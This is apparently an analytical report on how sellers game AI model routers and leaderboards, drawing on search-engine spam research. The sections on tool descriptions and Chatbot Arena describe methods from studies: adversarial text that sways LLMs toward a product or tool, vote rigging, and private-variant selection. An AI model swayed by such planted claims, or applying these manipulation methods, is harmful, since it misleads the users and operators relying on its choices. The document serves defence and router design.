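Suppose two thirds of queries are about football and one third about opera, and each of two publishers writes one page. If both write about football, the engine ranks each page first for half of the football queries, which is 1/3 of all queries. A publisher that switched to opera would also be ranked first for 1/3 of all queries, so neither has a reason to switch, and the third of users who search for opera find nothing. The price of anarchy is the best possible total benefit divided by the total in the worst stable outcome. Here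 it is 1 divided by 2/3, or 1.5. When every page covers a single topic and both publishers write equally well, no ranking rule can guarantee a lower figure.

Now suppose publishers can cover both topics on one page, and readers of either topic value such a page at 0.9, compared with 1 for a specialised page. Under strict relevance ranking, the specialised football page always wins football queries. A publisher that switched from football to a mixed page would win only the opera queries and earn 0.3, so it stays with football.

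If the engine instead chooses at random between a mixed page and a specialised football page, the mixed page wins half the football queries and all the opera queries, and earns 0.6. Both publishers then write mixed pages, and every reader gets a page worth 0.9, up from an average of 0.67. This requires the engine to sometimes rank the less relevant page first. The advantage depends on the mixed page being nearly as good as a specialised one. If it is worth no more than a third as much, no rule can guarantee a lower price of anarchy than relevance ranking.

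Ben Basat and colleagues also consider publishers with different abilities. Suppose one writes well about both topics, and the other is almost as good on the first but useless on the second. If the first topic is slightly more profitable, the stronger publisher chooses it and wins every query on it, leaving nobody to cover the second. Total benefit can fall to about half of what was possible. If the search engine instead tosses a coin to choose between pages of similar quality, the first topic becomes less attractive to the stronger publisher. With two publishers, this lowers the worst-case price of anarchy (the best possible total benefit divided by the total benefit at equilibrium) from 2 to at most 1.683.

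Providers face a similar choice when they decide which open-weight models to run. If a router sends every request to the best endpoint, a strong provider may do best by taking the most popular model's traffic from a rival that serves that model almost as well, even when a less popular model has no good endpoint. Dividing traffic between nearly equal endpoints, as OpenRouter's weighted random choice does, weakens that incentive. The theorems don't carry over exactly, because a provider with enough hardware can run many models.

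Strict ranking can also prevent a market from reaching a stable outcome. *The Search for Stability* (2023) analyses publishers that each start from a preferred page and lose something by changing it. If two publishers start from the same page and the loss from changing it is large enough, ranking the closest match first leaves no stable outcome in which each sticks to one page. Each gains by moving slightly closer to the query than the other, until the loss from moving exceeds the gain from ranking first and one gives up. The winner can then move back towards its preferred page, and the contest restarts. Providers that compete for all of a router's traffic could go through similar cycles of price or precision.

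### Authors copy the winner

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) studied what authors do when they don't know the ranking rule. The study was a contest among 52 students on an information retrieval course. Each student wrote short texts for three of 31 queries, such as "used car parts", and usually competed with four others on each query. After each of eight rounds the students saw the ranking and all the competing texts, and could revise their own. Good rankings earned extra credit in the exam.

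The ranking model combined 25 features of the text, none of which the students knew. The organisers also penalised texts that human judges considered stuffed with keywords, and ranked duplicates last.

Losers gradually made their texts more like those of previous winners, while winners tended not to change theirs. Raifer and colleagues trained a program to predict which previous loser would win next, using only measures of how each text had changed. It correctly classified 87.8% of texts as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for a rule that labelled every text a loser.

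They also show why it makes sense to imitate the winner. In a simple case, texts differ in only one respect, such as how often they repeat the query, and the score rises to a single peak and then falls as repetition increases. An author whose text is at 0.3 on this measure and loses to a text at 0.6 knows that the peak lies above 0.3. Moving down can't help, and moving far up may mean unnecessary rewriting, so the author moves a little towards the winner. This behaviour is an equilibrium if every author tries to minimise regret, which is the gap between their result and the best they could have achieved with full knowledge of the ranking rule.

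Human judges found fewer texts relevant as the contest went on, partly because of its design. Everyone started with a relevant example, and from the second round on, the organisers rewarded moving away from it. Keyword stuffing mostly declined until the fifth round, when the organisers raised the reward for a high rank. It then increased again. This suggests that larger rewards bring more manipulation, but the contest had no comparison group, so this isn't proven. The texts and the judges' ratings are public in the *ASRC2017* collection, so a designer can study the responses round by round.

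Keeping a rule secret therefore doesn't stop sellers from adapting to it, because they can copy whoever ranks highest, including any faults. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) warns that false information on one highly ranked page could spread as others copy it.

A provider can see a leading rival's price and speed, but not always its precision or the quality of its answers. It is therefore likely to match the price and speed first, in the cheapest way it can.

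Kurland and Tennenholtz also criticise the usual practice of testing a ranking rule on a fixed collection of pages, because it leaves out how the people who write the pages react to the rule. Replaying last month's requests through a new routing rule has the same weakness. A designer can do better by paying a few engineers to act as rival providers, showing them the results after each round, and measuring answer quality at both the start and the end.

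### A forecast for routers

The closest parallel to a link farm is a company that lists duplicate endpoints under several names. If a router divides traffic equally among five equivalent endpoints, each gets 20%. If one company then lists its endpoint under two more names, it has three of the seven and gets 43%. Even poor duplicates could gain traffic, because OpenRouter's default sends poor providers a little, much as PageRank gives every page a small score for existing. If each endpoint's share were 1%, ten poor duplicates would collect 10%. Where a router judges providers against the median, duplicates would also pull the median towards themselves.

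A provider can also escape a bad record by changing its name. The original Auto Exacto rule tried providers with insufficient data before those it had deranked, so a deranked provider would have moved up by closing its endpoint and reopening it under another name. TrustRank suggests a remedy, which is to attach starting traffic and past performance to the verified company behind an endpoint rather than to the endpoint itself.

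A launch price below cost works like a honey pot, and its value to the provider depends on how quickly whoever chooses the model reacts to price changes. A router that compares effective prices sends traffic only while the price is low, so the provider gains little lasting benefit. People react more slowly, so a low launch price that takes a model to the top of a ranking by token usage can win customers who stay after the price rises.

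OpenRouter's Auto Router is less vulnerable to this tactic because it ranks models by spending. A developer that halves a model's price must more than double the model's usage to move it up the ranking, and a free model generates no spending.

The table sets out the forecast. "Demonstrated" means that researchers have produced the effect in tests, not that sellers are known to use it.

| Search tactic | Counterpart in routing | Signal exploited | Status |
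|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | Add programming or maths terms to prompts, through software that writes them | A learned router's prediction of which model will do best | Effect demonstrated; use by sellers only predicted |
| Meta-tag spam | Fill a tool's description with attractive claims | The seller's description | Demonstrated |
| Link farm | List duplicate endpoints under several names | Traffic shares and comparisons with the median | Only predicted |
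| Paid links | Buy large amounts of one's own model's output | Rankings by tokens or spending | Only predicted |
| Expired domains | Reopen a demoted endpoint under a new name, or buy a provider with a good record | Past performance | Only predicted |
| Honey pot | Launch below cost, then raise the price | Price and rankings by tokens | Free launches observed; use to gain lasting rank only predicted |
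| Content farm | Publish many slightly altered copies of one model, each named after a popular task | Model names and descriptions | Only predicted |
| Cloaking | Recognise test traffic and treat it better | Benchmark scores | Only predicted for providers |
| Redirection | Advertise one model and run a cheaper version | The model's name | Weaker copies observed; intent not established |
| Hidden text | Report tokens that the customer cannot check | Throughput, if the router uses the provider's count | Profitable overreporting demonstrated; effect on routing only predicted |
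| Bad links aimed at a rival | Open accounts and put a rival on their ignore lists | Customers' ignore lists | Only predicted |
| Copying the winner | Match the leading provider's visible numbers by the cheapest means | Price and speed | Demonstrated in search contests; only predicted in routing |

The closest observed case to cloaking came in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation in Chatbot Arena and released a different version to the public. Meta labelled the entry as experimental, so the difference was not fully hidden, but many readers took the entry's rank to be that of the released model.

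### Where the analogy fails

Search engines had to handle pages from millions of strangers. New pages cost almost nothing, and no central authority vouches for the people who write them, as Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* points out. A router that buys from a few dozen companies can verify who owns them, test every endpoint and write penalties into contracts. This makes duplicate endpoints much easier to rule out than link farms were, provided the router checks ownership as well as names.

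Having few sellers also limits how a router can punish them. Google could push J.C. Penney down the results because plenty of other shops sold dresses. A router with only two providers for a model may have to choose between keeping a bad one and leaving its customers with no backup when the other fails.

Extra traffic also costs a provider money, because every answer takes computing power. A link farm, by contrast, costs about the same whether ten people or ten million visit the target page. If a provider's tactics attract more requests than it can serve, it will refuse or delay some of them, and a router can measure both the refusals and the delays.

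The most important difference is that a search engine can inspect a page before ranking it, whereas a router has to choose a provider before the answer exists. Suppose a provider charges 1 cent for an answer that costs 0.8 cents to produce properly and 0.5 cents with coarser quantization. Once it has won the request, using the coarser quantization raises its profit from 0.2 to 0.5 cents. A dishonest website has to show the crawler a different page from the one users see, but a provider only has to lower its quality after good answers have earned it a high rank.

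A router has evidence that search engines lacked, because every answer passes through it on the way to the customer. It can count errors and measure delays on real traffic, but judging whether a well-formed answer is correct remains difficult.

Both sides can also react faster than they could in search. Website owners often waited weeks to see whether a change had worked, and the students in Raifer and colleagues' contest had only eight rounds. Auto Exacto rechecks providers almost 300 times a day, so a provider could lower its precision slightly, watch its traffic and reverse the change if traffic fell. Random variation in traffic would slow this learning. A router could slow it further by delaying its response to small changes while still reacting immediately to outages.

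The analogy fits best where anyone can offer something for selection. Like early search engines, AI agents that choose among publicly listed tools face many unknown sellers who write their own descriptions. A company that routes requests among six providers under contract faces a more ordinary purchasing problem, in which the main danger is that quality will slip after the sale.

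## Decide how far to trust self-descriptions, votes and usage counts

Some selection signals come from people with a stake in the router's choice. Sellers rate and describe their own products, a model's supporters can vote for it, and anyone can pay to raise its usage count. A router can still use such signals if distorting them costs more than it earns, or if it can check them against something the seller doesn't control.

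### Quality scores that sellers give themselves

When one AI agent hands a task to another, it may choose by the quality score each candidate advertises. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) simulated ten candidates whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's.

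Across 100 tasks, a router that always picked the candidate claiming the highest quality got an average quality of 0.55. Picking at random gave 0.68, and picking by true quality gave 0.95. The router did worse by using the claimed scores than it would have by ignoring them, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox.

When a router picks the candidate that claims the highest quality, the result depends on who exaggerates. A candidate with a true quality of 0.55 that claims 0.97 beats an honest rival at 0.95, and the user gets a below-average answer every time. If the exaggerator's true quality were 0.85, the user would still do better than with a random choice. Prakash varied the number of candidates, the share that inflated their scores and the size of the inflation. Routing by claims never matched routing by true quality, and it did worse than random choice in 10 of 36 configurations, mostly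 those where at least 30% of candidates inflated their scores by a medium or large amount.

The paradox also occurs only if some candidates stay honest. If all ten claimed a perfect score, the claims would carry no information and the router would in effect choose at random. The router therefore probably does worse than random only temporarily, until the honest candidates inflate their scores too.

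Prakash also ran a small test with real models: Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy had the highest claimed quality, so it won every task when the router chose by claims. Its answers to ten reasoning tasks averaged 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random and always choosing Sonnet, the best model, both averaged 9.30. The difference is four points in total across the ten tasks, and Sonnet was the judge, so the test adds little to the simulation. The simulation shows that unchecked claims can do harm, but it doesn't measure how often sellers inflate them.

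As a remedy, Prakash proposes labelling every quality score with one of four grades that show its origin. The weaknesses in the last column are not from the paper.

| Grade | Where the score comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-claimed | The seller | Inflating it costs nothing |
| Runtime-observed | The router's own measurements of the seller's recent work | Newcomers have no record, and some kinds of quality are hard to measure |
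| Issuer-attested | A named third party that vouches for the seller | The third party may be careless, or in the seller's pay |
| Externally benchmarked | An outside service that runs standard tests | The seller may prepare for the tests or recognise them |

The last two grades are attestation, meaning evidence from someone other than the seller. A score also needs a date and a subject area, because a seller can replace the model after the test, and a good result in programming is no evidence about legal advice. The precision a provider declares for its endpoint is only self-claimed.

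In the simulation, the "attested" scores were the true ones. No real issuer is that accurate, and Prakash acknowledges that the system for signing, dating and withdrawing such scores does not yet exist. Until it does, a router can treat self-claimed scores as a reason to test a seller but give those scores no weight when choosing a seller.

### Descriptions that a model reads

A tool's description is vaguer than a score, but it can have more influence because the model reads it when deciding which tool to call. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested this on commercial systems. They set up 50 web pages for invented products and added text to some of them to sway a model, sometimes hiding it from human visitors. They then asked AI search engines for recommendations.

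Before the manipulation, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34% of the time and real cameras from established brands 57.9% of the time. With the added text, it recommended the invented cameras 59.4% of the time. The team had to direct the search engine to the team's own site, because the pages were too obscure to appear otherwise. The test therefore shows only what happens once a page is among the candidates.

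The same method worked on plugins, outside tools that a chatbot can call. A manipulated news plugin became up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as its competitors, and in some cases its selection rate rose from zero to over 90%. Mild praise in the description had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims worked even without any instruction to the model.

When several sellers manipulated the same model, all of them tended to lose. Claude 3 Opus, used through the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once it found several manipulated pages. When choosing among news plugins, it went back to a neutral one or used none. But a seller that stayed honest usually did even worse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by cheating whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if nobody had cheated. A router therefore can't rely on sellers to restrain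 themselves.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a tool's description. For tasks that needed one tool, they offered the model two identical copies of it and edited the description of one. When the only edit was an added sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and urging the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models.

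Other edits worked only on some models. GPT-4.1 used a tool up to 44% more than an otherwise identical one if the description mentioned a well-known company or person, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. Of ten models, o4-mini, a reasoning model, was the most easily swayed by assertive wording, so its reasoning did not protect it. These models are old, and newer ones may react differently.

Users lost nothing in this experiment, because both copies did the same job. That probably also explains why one boastful sentence had so much effect here while Nestaas and colleagues needed extreme claims, since a small advantage is enough to decide between equal tools. The experiment doesn't show that a boast would outweigh a visible difference in what two tools can do. Adding a usage example also won traffic, but that isn't gaming, because it helps the model call the tool correctly.

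Position mattered as much as wording. When the two descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. A marketplace that lists tools alphabetically, or sells the top position, would unintentionally send more traffic to the tools listed first.

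Neither team tested a defence. Nestaas and colleagues couldn't, because the systems belonged to other companies, although Microsoft added protections after they reported the problem in March 2024. They discuss filtering hidden text and training models to ignore instructions inside documents, but neither would catch a false claim in visible text. Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording can solve the problem, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving the model records of each tool's past performance, collected by a trusted third party or by many agents together.

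A router can also split the decision in two. The model reads the descriptions only to work out which tools can do the job, and a fixed rule then chooses among those tools by price, speed and record of finished tasks. Boasts would then help a seller only if they got an unsuitable tool onto the shortlist. The router could limit that too, by writing the descriptions itself from a standard form and shuffling their order. This design is untested, but the method of Faghih and colleagues offers an easy way to test it, which is to list one tool twice, edit one description and measure how far the traffic moves from an even split.

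### The best of 27

Votes come from users, so they ought to be more independent than anything a seller writes. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns visitors' choices between two anonymous answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If models A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, but differences near the top are much smaller. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a gap of 56 points, or about three per place, so small errors can move a model several places.

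In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined two million of these contests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The team found that Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March. Developers could test many variants this way and publish only the one with the best score.

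Picking the highest-scoring variant raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because the number of votes is limited. Suppose the typical size of that error, called the standard error, is 10 points. The largest of 27 such errors is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the winner's score is about 20 points too high. Near the top, where places are three points apart, that moves it up six or seven places. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 6 points with two variants to 15 with ten and 22 with fifty. It shrinks faster with more votes, because four times as many votes halve both the standard error and the overstatement.

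This calculation doesn't measure what Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores or how Meta chose among them. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10.

LMArena, which ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these margins overlap, so the two scores don't conflict. That is correct, but the ranking still put one copy well above the other, and many readers look only at the rank. The company also said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

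The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the calculation above if the standard error is 5 points instead of 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena side, objects that the simulation conflated picking a variant that is really better, which is a proper use of a benchmark, with picking a lucky one.

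New votes separate a variant's real quality from its luck in testing. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The winner will then measure about 28 points above the average variant, of which 14 points are real and 14 are luck. If the site discards the test votes and starts again, the winner's score should settle about 14 points above the average. Hays and colleagues likewise point out that private testing gives no advantage through luck as long as the published score uses only new votes.

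Even when voters really do prefer a model, it may not serve users' needs better. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is true only to the extent that people prefer the more useful answer, and a developer can tune a model to please voters without making it more correct.

Private tests also give developers prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and is judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about human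 votes.

### What Arena changed

Arena has since dealt with part of the problem. After the episode with the special version of Llama 4, it said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its policy (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began to remove votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The next day it added a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in.

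The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still let every developer test multiple private variants. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It has not adopted their proposals to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three.

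The rules don't specify whether Arena drops the old votes once enough new ones have arrived. If it pools them, the effect of early luck shrinks slowly. A score that was 20 points too high after 3,000 test votes would still be 10 points too high after 3,000 new ones. Anyone who feeds Arena scores into a router can avoid the problem by ignoring preliminary scores and, where Arena publishes the votes cast after release, recalculating the other scores from those votes alone.

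### Extra copies in public

A developer can get a similar advantage without private testing by releasing several near-identical models. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy of any model with a realistic chance of coming first raises its developer's chance of winning. Their proof assumes that every voter behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the advantage comes from chance alone. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance. In simulations based on real Arena scores, one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more.

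Hays and colleagues propose requiring each developer to rank its own models before the votes come in. No model could then score higher than one its developer ranked above it. In the example of the two identical copies that scored 1052 and 1069, the second copy would keep its 1069 if the developer had ranked it first. If the developer had ranked the other copy first, both would end up at 1052. Since the developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, its best score would average 1060.5, no more than it would expect from a single copy.

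The rule can hurt an honest developer. Suppose a company ranks its closed model above its open-weight one, and the closed model scores low by chance. The cap then lowers the open-weight model's score too, and that model may have been competing for first place on a separate list of open models. Applying the cap within each list solves this. Hays and colleagues also propose a version that enforces the developer's order only where the margins of error overlap, so that a wrong order does no lasting damage.

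### Rigged votes and slanted prompts

Outsiders can also cast dishonest votes. The site hides which models are answering, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers could recognise a chosen model's answers with about 95% accuracy. In the paper's simulation, an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared needed 3,127 votes to move it from fifth place to first. Because the model seldom came up, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those votes.

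Dishonest votes on other models can also raise a model's rank. If a close rival loses a vote, its score falls, and the attacker's favourite may pass it without being in that matchup. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) improved rankings this way with only hundreds of votes. Min's team and Huang's team both worked on copies of past voting data. Arena told Huang's team, some of whom helped to develop the site, that it knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

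Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Arena already had some protection against bots and was adding logins. Refusing repeated prompts would help more, because the attacker would have to prepare a new prompt each time for about $2.20, or about $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. A developer promoting its own model could avoid much of this expense by giving the model's answers a hidden mark that only the developer can recognise.

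Searching for abnormal voters catches careless attackers, but it misses those who vote in line with the published ranking whenever the model they are promoting isn't in the comparison. Arena could expose them by publishing slightly wrong rankings and checking whose votes match the errors, though honest readers would see the errors too.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to raise a model's ranking without dishonest votes. The model's supporters send prompts that it handles unusually well, then vote for whichever answer is better. In a test on about 100,000 past votes, extra prompts in Hungarian lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing prompts by other features, such as creativity or the need for maths, worked nearly as well and would be harder to spot.

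They also added as many as ten copies of an unrelated model that the favourite beat more easily than its rivals did. This moved models up by as many as 15 places, or up to 45 when combined with slanted prompts, though most models moved much less. The number of votes or prompts needed grows roughly in line with the size of the dataset, so an attack on Arena's main text ranking, which has over five million votes, would need about 50 times as many.

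None of the defences that Fleisig and colleagues tested removes the problem. When wins by strong models were given more weight, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly. They suggest countering slanted prompts by grouping prompts by type and giving every group a fixed weight. If Hungarian counts for 1% of the score, adding ten thousand Hungarian prompts doesn't raise that share. A router's designer can choose weights that match the customers' mix of work, which also makes the score more relevant to them.

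### From votes to learned routers

Votes also affect routing when they are used to train a router like RouteLLM. Each training example consists of a prompt, the two models that answered it and the winner, so the router in effect bases its choice on which model won on similar prompts.

A learned router is easier to mislead on a narrow subject than a ranking that averages over all subjects. Suppose that 800 of 80,000 training votes concern legal contracts, and the strong model won 480 of them, or 60%. Adding 200 dishonest votes for the weak model would reduce the strong model's share to 48%. A router that calls the strong model only when its chance of winning exceeds 50% would then send all contract work to the weak one. The added votes make up about 0.25% of the data and would hardly change an overall ranking. This prediction is based on arithmetic rather than an observed attack.

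Honest votes can mislead a router too. Votes for a special version of a model train the router on a version that customers may be unable to buy. Training data from before September 2025 also includes votes that Arena's newer filter would have removed.

Anyone training a router on votes can discard votes for unreleased variants, limit how many each account contributes, and set aside prompts with checkable answers, such as programming tasks that come with tests. If voters favour one model on a subject but another answers more of the checkable prompts correctly, the router's developers should examine the votes on that subject before using them to route traffic.

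### Usage as a vote with money

Usage looks like better evidence than votes, because customers have work to get done and usually pay for the models they use. Arena has also moved in this direction with Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, which ranks models partly by what people do during a task, such as downloading the resulting file, trying again or expressing disapproval.

Measures based on behaviour can still reward the wrong thing. One of Agent Arena's scores originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. According to Arena's changelog, this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit, while a model that got everything right earned none. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge. A router that treats long conversations as a sign of satisfaction would have the same problem, since users also keep talking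 when the answers are bad.

Another weakness of usage rankings is that sellers can pay for their place, most simply by launching a model for free. How much of the gain in tokens lasts after prices return to normal is not well established. A ranking's operator could find out by comparing each model's share of traffic before, during and a month after the free period. If a model's share goes from 1% to 5% and back to 1.2%, the launch mostly brought publicity. The January study of OpenRouter traffic found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand, which suggests that many customers with valuable work would not follow a free offer.

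OpenRouter's Auto Router ranks models by spending, so free use doesn't raise a model's rank. A developer could still buy its own model's output through other accounts, a practice similar to wash trading in stock markets, though nobody is known to have done this. Suppose customers spend $25,000 a day on one type of task within one price tier. A developer with no genuine sales there could reach 20% of the total by spending $6,250 a day on its own model. Most of that money would come back to the developer, so its real cost would be only the aggregator's fee and the computing power.

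The table compares four ways to measure usage. The effects are predictions.

| Measure | Effect of a free launch | Effect of buying from oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Rises at once | Rises |
| Spending | None while the model is free | Rises, and most of the money returns |
| Number of paying customers | None while the model is free | Rises only with many funded accounts |
| Customers who stay after a price rise | Rises only if the launch won lasting users | Rises only if the purchases continue |

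Ranking by number of customers gives a hobbyist as much weight as a large company. A compromise is to rank by spending but limit how much each customer can contribute. With a limit of $100 a day for each verified customer, the developer in the example would need 63 verified customers instead of one.

A router that ranks models by usage should also exclude requests for which it chose the model. Otherwise, its past choices count as evidence for choosing the same model again, and an early leader can keep its position after better models arrive.

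### Ignore lists

When OpenRouter chose its first Exacto endpoints, it used customers' lists of providers to ignore. These lists show which providers customers avoid, and they may reflect failures that automatic measurements miss, such as answers that are well formed but wrong. But a customer may also exclude a provider because of the country it operates in, its rules on keeping data, or a fault that it fixed a year ago.

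The router can make sabotage by rivals expensive by counting an exclusion only if the customer had already bought a substantial amount from the provider. A rival would then have to buy that much from the provider before it could harm it. Exclusions should also expire after a few months unless the customer renews them.

Even then, an ignore list works better as an alarm than as a penalty. When many established customers drop a provider in the same week, the router can test that provider's answers immediately and cut its traffic only if the tests confirm a problem. If the alarm is false, the router has run a few extra test prompts and the provider loses no traffic.

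## Measure each provider's quality with benchmarks and live traffic

A router can measure quality itself instead of relying on what sellers and voters tell it. It can send the same questions to every endpoint of a model and compare the answers, and it can inspect the answers it passes on to customers. Every provider gets the same test questions, but asking many of them is expensive. Live requests cost nothing extra, though the results are harder to compare because each provider gets a different mix of requests.

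Endpoints that share a model's name can differ in many ways besides accuracy. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that, among hosted open-weight models in late 2025, listed prices varied less than speed, maximum input length, supported features and error handling. They therefore compare each provider's version of a model at a given time, rather than treating versions with the same name as equivalent. A fair test uses the same prompt, reasoning effort and maximum answer length for every provider, and records the date.

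### Two benchmarks for every endpoint

OpenRouter regularly runs two benchmarks on every provider of the models it has enrolled. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. By default, OpenRouter runs through the questions ten times and shuffles the answer options the same way for every endpoint. OpenRouter uses the benchmark as a cheap health check. According to its *GPQA Diamond* page, a sudden drop in the score of a model that normally does well usually means something in the endpoint or the routing has broken.

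In Tau2-Bench Airline, the model plays a support agent that must follow an airline's policies and use tools to change bookings or issue refunds. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the customer. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, the checker carries out the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for any text the customer needed to receive, such as an amount of money. A task scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. In one run, GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five reservations but scored 0 because it told the customer that this had saved $14,965, when the true figure was $23,553.

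The checker also makes mistakes. An agent that gives the saving as "$23,552.50" fails because the checker looks for "23553", and an agent that refuses every request passes all the tasks in which refusing is correct. The simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation too early. Because every endpoint faces the same checker and customer, these faults distort comparisons between providers less than they distort the absolute scores. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test reports that 24 of its 50 tasks have known faults in the grading or the instructions. OpenRouter uses a later version with verified tasks, as Oliva notes.

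OpenRouter describes the airline benchmark as hard to game because an agent that has seen a task before still has to carry out each step. This protects against memorised answers, but a provider could still recognise the airline's public policy manual in requests and treat those requests better.

OpenRouter sends each run to a single endpoint and doesn't reroute failed requests, so the score reflects only that endpoint. A run counts only if it includes at least 50 GPQA questions or 45 airline tasks. For routing, OpenRouter combines the past 32 days of results and compares them with Auto Exacto's pass mark, which is two standard deviations (2σ) below the early median, or baseline. Each new result can move the mark during about the first 21 days of testing. OpenRouter's public leaderboards use a 90-day window, so they react more slowly than the routing does.

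### How much of a gap is chance

If an endpoint answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 4.2 points at 90% accuracy on the minimum of 50 GPQA questions, and 6.5 points at 75% accuracy on the minimum of 45 airline tasks. Two equally good endpoints would typically differ by about 6 points on a single GPQA run of that size and 9 points on a single airline run. Asking all 198 GPQA questions ten times reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points.

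The formula somewhat overstates the noise when every endpoint gets the same questions. If a model always solves 170 of the 198 questions and always fails another 10, only the remaining 18 can produce a difference by chance. A designer can therefore compare endpoints question by question, and should make sure that partial runs cover the same questions.

The number of endpoints matters as much as the number of questions. If σ consisted purely of noise, an honest endpoint would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the baseline. In a pool of 30 honest endpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%, rising to about 75% with two independent benchmarks. False alarms also accumulate over time. A year contains 11 separate 32-day windows, so each honest endpoint would have at least a 22% chance of failing a single benchmark at some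 point in the year.

Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but delays detection. If every day has equal weight in the 32-day score and an endpoint at the baseline suddenly becomes 10 points worse, its score will have fallen by 10 × d/32 points after d days. The score will take about 19 days to cross a threshold 6 points below the baseline. After a 20-point drop in quality, it would take about 10 days, and after a 5-point drop it would never cross the threshold.

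The table shows the trade-off for an endpoint that answers ten questions a day and whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The delays don't account for random variation after the drop.

| Window | Threshold at 2 standard errors | Delay | Threshold at 3 standard errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.2 points | 5 days | 10.8 points | Average never reaches it |
| 14 days | 5.1 points | 7 days | 7.6 points | 11 days |
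| 32 days | 3.4 points | 11 days | 5.0 points | 16 days |

With the threshold set at two standard errors, about half of all pools of 30 honest endpoints would have at least one endpoint below it at any given time. At three standard errors, only 4% would. Asking four times as many questions halves every threshold in the table but quadruples the cost.

A cheaper solution is to retest any endpoint that fails. If an endpoint has to fail two independent tests, each with a threshold of two standard errors, the chance of a false alarm in a pool of 30 honest endpoints falls from 50% to about 1.5%. The router would have to retest fewer than one of them per round on average. The retest has to use new answers, because otherwise a bad run stays in the 32-day average and counts against the endpoint twice.

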